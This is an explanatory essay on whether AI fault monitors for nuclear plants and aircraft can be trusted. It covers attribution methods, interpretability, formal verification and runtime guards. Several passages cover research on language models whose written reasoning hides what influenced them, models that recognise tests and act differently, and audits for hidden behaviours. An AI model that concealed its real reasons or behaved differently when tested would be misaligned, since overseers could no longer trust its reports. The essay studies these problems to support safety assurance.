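An explanation that changes completely when a sensor reading varies slightly is of little use to an engineer. Suppose a pump's two bearings have warmed by 4.1 and 4.0 degrees, and a model scores the pump by the larger rise. If LIME's neighbourhood is much narrower than a tenth of a degree, its approximation gives all the weight to the first bearing. If noise then lowers that bearing's reading by 0.2 degrees, all the weight moves to the second bearing, although the score falls by only 0.1.

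Marginal Shapley values barely change in this example, moving from 2.1 and 2.0 to 1.95 and 2.05 if a missing reading counts as normal. LIME would also be steadier with a larger σ, so the apparent cause of the alarm depends partly on a setting the technician probably never sees.

LIME's categories can be narrow. In one of VIPER's charts, it treats any motor current between 258.66 and 260.39 amps as a single category, so a change of 2 amps, less than 1 percent, would put the pump in a different category with its own weight.

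### What no attribution can settle

If sensors A and B always agree, a model that reads only A, a model that reads only B and a model that averages them give the same output on every real record. A method that runs the models only on realistic readings therefore gives all three the same explanation, and cannot always assign zero importance to a sensor that a model ignores. To distinguish the models, a method has to use combinations such as a high A with a normal B. The training data contain no such combinations, so a neural network's output for them may be more or less arbitrary.

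Therefore, no method can both stay within realistic data and always identify the unused sensor. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) similarly uses two linked inputs, one of which the model ignores, to show that conditional credits can mislead when inputs are highly correlated. The size of the error depends on the data, not the model. If B predicted only half of A's rise, the conditional credits for the same model would be 3 for A and 1 for B, instead of 2 each.

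Adding up credits also hides how readings work together. Three different models can all produce credits of 2 and 2 when both sensors read 4 above normal:

| Model | Shapley version | Score if only A returns to normal | Score if only B returns to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses A and ignores B | conditional | 0 | 4 |
| Averages A and B | marginal | 2 | 2 |
| Scores 4 only if both are high, which is rare | marginal | 0 | 0 |

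A technician who has only the credits cannot predict how repairing one sensor will affect the alarm. So the explanation would fail the prediction test for faithfulness, even though the program calculated every number correctly.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can write its own explanation, which is much easier to read than a list of credits. VIPER uses language models to describe its charts, and Walker and colleagues found that one model correctly identified the most important reading in a LIME chart. But it expanded DT, the label for differential temperature, as "Digital Thermometer" and, when describing another screen, as "Decision Tree". Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, and an engineer can check a description against the chart.

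Checking is harder when the language model makes the diagnosis itself and writes out its reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful if information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps, but a model can also use information that never appears in those steps. Suppose a supervisor has written "probably the bearing again" in the shift log. The language model reads the log, diagnoses a worn bearing and writes two paragraphs about vibration. It doesn't mention the supervisor's note, even though it would have diagnosed a blocked inlet without it.

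Researchers measure this by putting hints into exam questions. Among the cases where a hint changed the model's answer, they count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 measurements of 25 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 models with public parameters on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

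How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They did so 53.9 percent of the time when the hint was an answer suggested by someone else, as in the shift log. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. An operator whose screen shows only the final answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

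These rates depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The models also have successors, and training predicted the rate better than size did, so a plant would have to measure the rate for whichever model it planned to use.

Exam questions may also make the models' reasoning look less faithful than it would be in a plant. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model may answer an exam question from memory, but it might need written steps to compare 53 readings over an hour. Xin's puzzle experiment, in which capable models depended on their written steps for hard problems, is consistent with this. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites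 Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often continue to write reasoning long after settling on an answer.

Engineers can test whether the written steps affect the diagnosis. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several ways, such as asking for the answer without reasoning, inserting an error into the reasoning, or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the diagnosis stays the same with filler, it did not depend on the steps. These tests can still miss the influence of the supervisor's note, because a model may use both the note and its written steps.

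*Position* (2026) describes a test in which the tester changes the factors that a model's explanation cites as decisive, then checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. If the explanation cites vibration, for example, the tester lowers the vibration and leaves the log unchanged. The same comparison can serve as a training goal, which might make later models' explanations more faithful.

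### Why defenders still use these methods

Many defenders do not need an explanation to account for the model completely. They use it as a debugging aid, to decide where to look, and then test what they find. At Salem, the credit assigned to the bearing led the team to suspect that the season was a factor, which engineers could check in other ways. An explanation that is wrong in some cases can still be useful if following a false lead takes an afternoon and following a true one prevents a missed fault. Young cites a similar argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's written reasoning may help people monitor it even when the reasoning does not exactly match the model's computation.

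Defenders can also test an explanation by deleting readings and checking how the model's output changes. In a fouling case from February 2018, SHAP attributed the diagnosis mostly to differential temperature. Idaho's XGBoost model, which can run with readings missing, gave fouling a probability of 94 percent with all five readings, 68 percent without differential temperature and 82 percent without motor current. These results agreed with SHAP's ranking, though only for one case.

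Training new models without a reading produced a different order of importance. On the test pump, a score that combines missed faults and false alarms was 0.88 without differential temperature, 0.89 without motor current and 0.82 without the outboard bearing's temperature, so the bearing temperature mattered most by this measure. A retrained model can find the same information in other readings, so this method shows what the task needs instead of what the original model used. To learn why last night's alarm sounded, an engineer should remove readings from the input of the model that raised it.

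A neural network usually can't run with an input missing, so the tester has to replace the deleted value and must again choose between the marginal and conditional versions. If the tester deletes sensor A's reading and substitutes an ordinary past value (the marginal version), the score falls from 4 to 0. If the tester substitutes the value that B implies (the conditional version), the score stays at 4 and A appears not to matter. A deletion test can therefore favour whichever explanation replaces missing values in the same way as the test.

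For engines, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, argue that researchers need better tests of explanations more than another network. They train three ordinary kinds of network on NASA's simulated engine data and design two checks. One deletes the readings that an explanation highlights and tests whether the predicted remaining useful life (RUL) changes. The other adds a little sensor noise and tests whether the explanation still ranks the readings in the same order. A developer could run both before delivering a monitor, and they would be a reasonable start on meeting EASA's objective that explanations be valid, which EASA does not explain.

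### A test with planted faults

Defenders often test an explanation method on a known fault and check whether it identifies the faulty part. This shows that the method can be useful, but the July explanation identified the right part and was still unfaithful. Testing faithfulness requires planting faults in the models as well as in the pump.

Testers could use a simulator to train 40 pump monitors. In the training data for 20 of them, bearing failures would occur throughout the year. For the other 20, nearly all failures would occur in summer, to encourage the monitors to rely on river temperature. The testers would then change only the river temperature reading given to each monitor, within its normal range, to confirm which ones had learned the shortcut. They could use the simulator to check that each combination of readings was physically possible.

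Next, the testers would introduce worn bearings, leaking seals and drifting sensors, and give analysts the resulting alarms with explanations from LIME, explanations from both versions of Shapley values, or no explanations. Without knowing how the monitors were trained, the analysts would have to identify those that used the shortcut and predict which alarms would clear if a given reading returned to normal. The testers would count the shortcuts found and the sound monitors wrongly flagged, then repeat the exercise with a little sensor noise. Another group would get only the dates of the training failures, since a reviewer could find this shortcut without any explanation.

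For a language model, the planted influence could be a false note in the shift log. Testers would run each case with and without the note. Whenever the note changed the diagnosis, they would check whether the explanation shown to the operator mentioned it.

If analysts with explanations found 18 of the 20 shortcuts and wrongly flagged only one sound monitor, a developer would have good evidence that the explanations reflect what such models compute. If the explanations mostly pointed to vibration when the monitors relied on river temperature, engineers should not use them to justify an alarm, however sensible they sounded. Even a good result would cover only the kinds of shortcut the testers thought to plant, so a reviewer could use the method to find some faults in a model but could not conclude from it that the model had none.

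## The view that a large model's internals can be read

The basic argument for mechanistic interpretability is that different computations can give the same outputs, so finding out how a model reached its answer requires examining the computation itself. For example, if two pressure sensors always agree, nobody can tell which one a model uses by running it only on realistic readings. An engineer who can inspect the network may be able to tell by tracing the connections from each sensor and finding that those from sensor B have no effect.

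*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes a description of the field's full ambition, which is to specify everything a network computes, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode (a program written in near-plain language). With such a specification, engineers could trace a requirement to the parts of a pump monitor that carry it out, as nuclear rules expect for conventional software. They could also find computations that serve no requirement, such as one that relies on river temperature. Nobody has produced a full specification for a large model, so the dispute is about how useful an incomplete account is.

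### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe tests whether a layer of a network contains a particular piece of information. To find out whether a pump monitor represents the season, an engineer runs it on several thousand old records, saves the activations h of one layer and labels each record "summer" or "winter". A program then finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups:

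score = w · h + b

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. If the score also identifies the season in records the engineer held back, the layer contains information about the season.

Carmichael points out that a probe measures what a simple formula can extract from a model's activations, which may differ from what the model uses. For example, a monitor that reads river temperature would almost certainly encode the season in its activations, whether or not the season affected its alarms. Dreyer and colleagues add that a probe finds only what someone thought to look for.

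A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It works almost the opposite way from the NRC staff's pump autoencoder, which compresses readings into fewer numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers save a layer's activations from a finished model and train a small second network to rewrite them as a much longer list of features, for example 32 times as long. One common version is:

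z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

loss = mean squared error between x̂ and x + λ × average size of z

Here x is the saved activations, z is the strength of each feature and x̂ is the rebuilt activations. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second penalises active features, so training tends to leave only a few features active for each input. The aim is to undo superposition, in which a network stores several features in overlapping directions.

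Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. These names can be wrong, as the title *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* suggests. An engineer who named a feature "bearing wear" after looking at its 50 strongest examples might not know what else activates it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* suggests that the largest models may need tens to hundreds of millions of features, and naming 100 million by hand at one a minute would take 190 years. Researchers therefore use other models to write the names, and a reviewer would then have to check them.

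### Tracing a circuit and changing its parts

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. In the version of circuit tracing that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers first train a readable stand-in for the layers that compute most of the features. For one prompt, a program then calculates how much each active feature adds to later ones. In simplified form:

contribution = activation of the first feature × strength of its path to the second

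Suppose a "warm river" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a path of strength 0.6 to "bearing wear", while a "high vibration" feature has an activation of 1.5 and a path of strength 0.1 to it. Multiplying activation by path strength gives contributions of 1.2 and 0.15, so an engineer would see that the alarm depended mostly on the "warm river" feature.

Real graphs can be so large that researchers have to prune them to make them readable. The stand-in only approximates the original layers, so part of the mechanism may be missing. The method also takes the model's attention to each part of the text as given. If a language model diagnosed a worn bearing because of a supervisor's note in the shift log, the graph could show the note's influence but not why the model attended to it so strongly.

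To test such an account, researchers change the model while it runs. They can silence a part by setting its activation to zero, or patch it by copying in the activation from another case. For patching, an engineer might run the monitor on a July case with an alarm score of 0.9 and a January case with a score of 0.2. The engineer then repeats the July run with one part's activation taken from January. If the score falls to 0.34, the share of the difference that this part accounts for is:

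(0.34 − 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.9) = 0.8

Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it weakens the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour while everything outside it runs on activations from an unrelated or corrupted input. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites work showing that patching results can vary substantially with the method and the measure, and treats a result as evidence that a part contributes under one set of conditions, not as a full explanation. Silencing a part by setting it to zero can also mislead, because zero may be a value the part never normally takes, so the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the loss of information.

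### A language model adapted to boiling water reactors

Yoon Pyo Lee's *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) is the most direct attempt to apply these methods to nuclear power. Lee adapted Gemma-3-1b-it, a Google language model with a billion parameters, to answer questions about boiling water reactors. The adapted model does not read sensors, so it is closer to a document assistant than to a monitoring system.

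GPT-4o wrote 1,304 question-and-answer pairs from three sets of documents: 698 from reports on a reactor simulator, 506 from guidance on severe accidents and 100 from descriptions of plant systems. Lee used 80 percent for training and kept the rest, about 260 pairs, for evaluation. The training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds small trainable pieces throughout the network.

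Lee looked for the new knowledge by comparing the average activation of every unit in the final feed-forward layer before and after adaptation. The ranked changes levelled off after about the sixth unit, so Lee kept six. Five had become more active and one had become less active. Lee then silenced them one at a time and all together, and scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference text.

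| Version of the model | Average BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.027 |
| After adaptation | 0.150 |
| Unit 890 silenced | 0.150 |
| Unit 560 silenced | 0.152 |
| Unit 1066 silenced | 0.147 |
| All six units silenced | 0.139 |

Adaptation raised the score by 0.123, and silencing all six units lowered it by 0.011, about 9 percent of the gain. The fall was statistically significant, so it was probably not chance variation between questions. Lee writes that the method allows "domain expertise to be traced to verifiable neural circuits", but if the expertise had been mainly in the six units, silencing them should have brought the score close to 0.027, its level before adaptation.

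Lee does not report silencing six randomly chosen units for comparison. Removing any six might lower the score a little, so without that comparison we can't tell whether these six matter more than others. Silencing a few hundred random sets of six would have shown how often the score falls by 0.011. Lee also chose the units using the same questions that later tested them, but this is less of a problem than it could have been because the choice depended on changes in activation, not on the scores.

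Lee silenced something slightly different from what most researchers call a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the model's running total. The layer's output is the sum of those patterns. Lee's program set six of the more than one thousand positions in that output to zero. This removed a small part of every neuron's contribution but switched no neuron off. It also left in place whatever earlier layers had already added to those positions.

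Lee also did not trace connections between the units. Lee inferred a circuit because silencing the group did more harm than silencing any one unit, but several small, separate effects could add up to much of that harm.

BLEU is also a poor measure of expertise. It scores an answer by how many of its words and two-, three- and four-word sequences appear in a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "The valve opens when reactor pressure exceeds the limit". An answer with "closes" instead of "opens" scores 0.66, more than four times the adapted model's average, although following it could be dangerous. "Too much reactor pressure makes the valve open" is correct but scores zero under basic BLEU because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Lee acknowledges that BLEU does not capture factual accuracy and treats it as a measure of clarity and fluency.

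The score also depends on answer length. The original model's answers averaged 71.4 words and the adapted model's 22.9, and a long answer contains many words that don't appear in a short reference answer. Some of the 0.123 gain may therefore come from shorter answers rather than knowledge of reactors. Silencing the six units barely changed the length of the answers, so length does not explain the later fall in the score.

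The sample answers are more worrying than the average score. When asked what happens in a station blackout, the adapted model named the steam-driven pumps that keep water in the reactor. With the six units silenced, it answered only that a blackout is a loss of power and that the reactor will shut down, which leaves out detail an operator would miss. But the paper compares only three pairs of answers, and experts did not grade all 260 answers. Lee also suggests that unit 176 handles the logic of procedures, because silencing it produced a nonsensical answer about when to switch to the severe-accident guidelines. However, silencing that unit alone did not change the average score significantly.

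Lee proposes that plants record the activations of a model's key units when they qualify it, and later watch for departures from that record. In a frozen model, activations change only if the inputs do, so this would mostly detect unusual inputs. That is still useful, though a runtime guard could check the inputs directly.

The study shows that this kind of experiment on a nuclear language model requires only modest equipment and public code. With random controls, expert grading and a search through every layer, the same approach could give a reviewer a much better idea of where the adapted knowledge lies.

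### Time-series models and aircraft images

Researchers have done little of this work on models that process measurements. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) reports the first use of sparse autoencoders on a large general-purpose forecasting model, and knows of only one earlier mechanistic study of a time-series transformer, a small classifier. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) has since applied the method to medical data. None of the models in these studies processed data from a reactor, an aircraft or a spacecraft.

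Chronos-T5-Large is a 710-million-parameter model that forecasts one series of numbers at a time. Mishra trained sparse autoencoders at six points in the model, each with 8,192 features, and tested them on records from industrial equipment (electrical transformers). To name the features, Mishra ran the model on artificial series with known properties, such as a trend or a sudden jump, and checked which features responded. Mishra could name 17.2 percent of the features this way.

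One layer in the middle of the model's first half had 1,024 features associated with upward jumps. This is encouraging, because a monitor would need to detect jumps. But fewer than ten features in that layer matched downward jumps, which matter because a leak usually makes pressure fall. The model may represent falls in another way, or the naming method may have missed them. An engineer would want to know which explanation is right before using such a model to monitor a cooling circuit.

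Mishra removed features one at a time in 392 tests, and the forecasts got worse every time. In the middle layer, removing 64 features together raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32, so the model depended on them. The results for the last layer of the first half are more puzzling. Removing any one of 200 features there raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average and never more than 2.44. Yet when Mishra removed all 200 cumulatively, the error stayed flat, and in a smaller run with 64 features it fell from 3.62 to 2.73.

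If each feature mattered that much, removing 200 should have ruined the forecasts. Mishra suggests that some features in this layer suit other kinds of data and mildly harm these forecasts. The test itself is another likely cause. It removes a feature by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, and that replacement may cause most of the harm to the forecasts, whichever feature is removed. A reviewer who saw only the 392 harmful removals could conclude that Mishra had shown all the features to be important.

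Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoids this problem by measuring each removal against the copy with nothing removed, and adds the random comparison that Lee's study lacks. The network recognises 70 families of aircraft from photographs with 92.2 percent accuracy, but does not inspect the aircraft for damage. Sharma picked eight features that seemed to match parts such as landing gear, cockpits and cabin windows.

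Blurring the area of the photograph that activated a feature changed the network's answer 22 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for a random area. Silencing the feature never changed the answer, but it lowered the score for the correct aircraft by about 0.1, while silencing a random feature had almost no effect. The features pointed to parts of the picture that mattered, but each had only a small influence, and the network had plenty of other evidence. A licensing reviewer who wanted to know what would make the network fail would need to study groups of features, which Sharma recommends as the next step.

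*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) concludes that forecasting transformers do not need superposition. If that also holds for monitors that process sensor data, engineers might be able to read the monitors' neurons directly, without a second network.

### What the methods achieve on the largest models

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behaviour that researchers set out to explain. Variance is a squared quantity, so a circuit can explain most of it and still leave large errors. If a monitor's score typically varies by 4 points from case to case, a circuit that explains 80 percent of the variance predicts the score with a typical error of 1.8 points, and one that explains 60 percent has a typical error of 2.5 points. To reduce the error to 0.4 points, the circuit would have to explain 99 percent.

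Researchers at the company Goodfire are the most optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the neurons that seemed unreadable in a well-known image model. In later versions with better architecture, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) summarizes Goodfire's evidence, which includes the finding that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

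A reviewer would have to be careful with an average like that, because in monitoring the rare inputs are the faults. If the loss were 30 times as high on one input in a thousand and unchanged on the rest, the average would rise by only 2.9 percent.

Simple methods often do as well as these newer ones or better. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons selected to detect harmful text usually did worse than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a paper whose title states that automated interpretability scores do not distinguish trained models from random ones. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a good score alone is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Barez and colleagues complain that many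 studies leave out comparisons like these.

Results like these have changed the field's direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues, December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress.

These methods have been more successful in audits. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, much as Lee did, which helped auditors find behaviours deliberately hidden in the retrained model. Their comparison also suggested that most methods they tested for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge hide it instead of removing it. When a supplier delivers a new version of a monitor, a plant could use this approach to look for changes that the release notes do not mention.

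In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's study of whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. A monitoring model could have a similar problem without any awareness. If it were trained on both simulated and real readings, it might learn to tell them apart by their noise and respond differently to each. Good results in the simulator would then not carry over to the plant.

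Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work, and now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring a model's activations for misbehaviour that it does not put into words, and finding the causes of past incidents. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written steps may reveal less. This reason also applies to language models used for diagnosis.

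Researchers are quickly developing new tools for reading a model's internals. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. They ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's early experiments. An accident investigator might use such a lens to check whether a language model had represented a blocked inlet as a possible cause before it diagnosed a worn bearing.

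### Can a partial account support approval?

Supporters can point out that engineers approve a steel casing without accounting for every grain in the metal, because they know enough about steel to predict when the casing will fail. A circuit that explains most of a monitor's behaviour might eventually allow similar predictions. The comparison is weak because the circuit leaves some behaviour unexplained. Barez and colleagues note that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases, and handling edge cases is a monitor's most important work.

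A partial account is much better at showing that a monitor has a fault than at showing that it has none. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda on the search for misaligned goals in AI systems, where interpretability may demonstrate a problem "but failure to do so tells us little". How little depends on how often the search finds problems that are really there. Suppose one monitor in five has a hidden shortcut, and the search wrongly flags 10 percent of sound monitors. Testers can plant known shortcuts to measure the success rate:

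| Share of shortcuts the search finds | Chance that a monitor with a clean result has one | Planted shortcuts needed to show this, if the search finds them all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 5 |
| 90% | 2.7% | 29 |
| 99% | 0.3% | 299 |

The last column assumes 95 percent confidence. A search that finds half the shortcuts reduces the risk only from 20 to 12 percent, which would hardly justify removing another safeguard. If the search finds 90 percent of them, a clean result is useful evidence about the kinds of shortcut the testers planted.

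To check the claim that engineers understand the monitor's decisions, a reviewer needs to know how much of its alarm behavior their account covers. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when its score passes 10, and the engineers' account has never been wrong by more than 1.5 points. If the account predicts a score of 14, it explains the alarm, but if it predicts 10.8, an error within that range could put the actual score below the threshold. Coverage is the share of cases in which the predicted score is further from the threshold than the account's largest error. The engineers should report it separately for each type of fault, since 99 percent coverage of normal running could hide very poor coverage of seal leaks. They could pass the cases that the account doesn't cover to a person or a runtime guard.

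The acceptable error rate for an account of the monitor's internals depends on the safety case. If the safety case allows the monitor to miss one fault in 100, the account should mispredict the monitor's response to less than 1 percent of faults. About 300 correct predictions in a row, on faults from the whole operational domain, would show this with 95 percent confidence. A limit of one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 correct predictions in a row. Testing the monitor directly would take as many trials.

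Engineers have to run the monitor to check each prediction from an account of its internals. The account is therefore useful only if it adds something to direct tests, such as identifying a dangerous combination of readings that nobody had thought to test. It adds least when the suspected cause is a single input. Engineers can find out whether a monitor depends on river temperature, for example, by changing that reading alone. Internal methods offer more when the influence is spread over many readings, as the season's is, or comes from the meaning of a log entry.

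The reviewer should also ask whether the account is stable. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with different random starting points and settings. If a second sparse autoencoder has no counterpart to the "bearing wear" feature, a safety case should not rest on that feature. The engineers would have to repeat the analysis after retraining the model. Only the supplier could do this for a closed model, so an independent assessor should check the result.

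No published study of a reactor, aircraft or spacecraft monitor reports results close to these figures. Lee's six units account for 9 percent of a gain in word overlap, and Mishra could name fewer than one feature in five. At present, a reviewer could reasonably reject a monitor because of something found in its internals, but would need other evidence to approve one.

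## The view that testing and independent safeguards matter more than explanation

Evidence for approving a monitor can also come from outside the model. On this view, the model can stay opaque if engineers test its behaviour, keep it within conditions like those of the tests, and make sure something else catches its errors. Nuclear plants already treat their human operators much like this. Nobody can inspect an operator's reasoning directly, so plants rely on examinations, procedures and automatic shutdown systems.

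Adelard describes three arguments that engineers could make in a safety case for an AI component: that its failures do no harm, that other equipment or people prevent the harm, or that the component removes greater risks than it creates. Engineers can make any of these arguments without knowing how the model reaches its answers, as long as they know how it can fail.

### What RegLab concluded

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, has examined this question in its International Regulatory Laboratory (RegLab), a regulatory sandbox like ONR's for hypothetical uses of new technology. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project* describes a plan for four such exercises by 2027 and states that participants get neither a shortcut through licensing nor a regulator's endorsement. Sefta and Smeatham (2025), in *International Regulatory Sandbox*, trace the project to ONR's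 2023 sandbox and a 2024 international pilot, which considered AI that would define a plant's maintenance on its own or write its safety documents.

The first full exercise dealt with real-time monitoring. According to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, about 30 people met in Toronto on 23 and 24 October 2025, representing organisations in Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They imagined a model that reads many sensors and looks for departures from normal behaviour. It was meant to detect faults early, track how the plant's risk changes, schedule maintenance according to risk, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

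These purposes place very different demands on the model. A plant that uses the model only for early detection can keep its existing alarms and inspections, but running closer to the limits reduces the margin that protects the plant when the model misses something.

The participants wrote a mock case for the model's safety, security and environmental protection and examined it over two workshops. Ennuvo, a partner in the project, published the report in April 2026. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the main conclusion was that explainable AI is essential for justifying safety but not enough where a failure could have serious safety consequences. The participants wanted AI to "show its working" in a form that people can measure and audit, with defence in depth as the foundation.

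The participants wanted diverse and redundant barriers for running closer to the limits. The American Nuclear Society reports suggestions that a physics model or fixed rules could confirm the AI's output, or that the AI could provide a second opinion on a conventional analysis. The participants also wanted independent checks of the data and tight boundaries to keep the model within the conditions its training covered. They suggested basing expectations of AI on the industry's long experience of human decisions. That comparison is useful but limited, because operators can answer questions and engineers are more familiar with operators' mistakes than with an AI's.

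RegLab therefore supports only part of the case for opaque models. Its participants relied on barriers for the most dangerous uses but still wanted explanations. Their conclusion is expert opinion, since nobody built or tested a monitor. The conclusion agrees with British research that ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) summarises. The researchers found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but thought that plants could use AI in many applications if they combined it with other technology.

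### Proving that a network meets a requirement

A test checks one set of readings, while formal verification uses mathematics to check every set within a stated range. It can prove that a network meets a requirement throughout that range, or find readings for which the network does not. An engineer needs the network's parameters and a precise requirement to do this, but not an explanation of how the network works.

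Suppose a tiny pump monitor, with invented numbers, turns vibration v (in millimetres per second) and river temperature t (in °C) into a score:

a = max(0, v − 4)

b = max(0, t − 10)

score = a + b

The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above 5. In July, with v at 5 and t at 22, the score is 13. The engineers want an alarm for any vibration from 5 to 8, at any river temperature from 0 to 25.

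Each of the two units either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. Once the verification program assumes which of these each unit does, only simple linear equations remain. Two units give four cases, but v is never below 5, so the first unit is always active and the program has only two cases to check. If the river is at 10 degrees or colder, b is zero and the score cannot exceed 4. The program would report that the requirement fails, for instance at a vibration of 5 and a temperature of 6, and it would need no records of winter failures to do so.

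In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory of certified aircraft computers. Developers replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network reads five quantities, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five options: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

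Each network has 300 units like those in the pump example, and each unit has two cases, which makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a unit into its cases only when it has to. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the limits on the others often determined which case applied. The table shows some of the results.

| Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
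|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar encounters, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | 42 | proved for all |
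| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false |

The failure in the last row confirmed that a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The team judged this acceptable, so the problem was in the requirement. Engineers would find it much harder to write correct requirements for a monitor that reads 53 sensors over time.

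A proof can also cover too little. Each requirement in the table concerns a single piece of advice, but an aircraft has to stay safe through a whole encounter. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks' advice together with the aircraft's movements and found the prototype unsafe even if the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows the advice instantly and the other aircraft flies straight.

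Researchers still use ACAS Xu to compare verification tools. Reluplex took an average of more than two and a half hours to prove the first requirement in the table for one network. The 2026 competition for such tools allowed an average of about two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. The other networks in the competition show what sizes researchers now attempt:

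| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

A verification attempt can end without an answer, and many of the problems cover only a small region around one example. For the remaining-life networks, which Collins Aerospace supplied, some problems involve checking whether the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5 to 40 percent. Others involve checking whether the estimate falls within an expected range when the readings do. The NRC staff's pump autoencoder is about as large as the biggest of these networks but would be harder to verify, because its LSTM units use smooth curves that do not divide neatly into two cases.

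A network's size alone is a poor guide to what a tool can prove about it. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its verification problems involve changing only a single pixel. The vision transformers were cut down to two or three layers because transformers are difficult to verify, and they classify only about 60 percent of images correctly. A language model with a billion parameters is about 13,000 times larger than these transformers. Formal verification is therefore a realistic option for a small monitor with clear requirements, but not yet for a language model that diagnoses faults.

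### A runtime guard in operation

Adelard points out that a conventional program can rarely check whether an AI component's answer is correct, because if it could, the plant would use that program instead. A runtime guard therefore checks something simpler, usually whether acting on the answer could be dangerous.

Suppose a model monitors two cooling pumps and can switch from one to the other. The plant needs a flow of 100 litres per second. A guard, which is a short program with its own flow meters, lets the model stop one pump only when the other is delivering the required flow.

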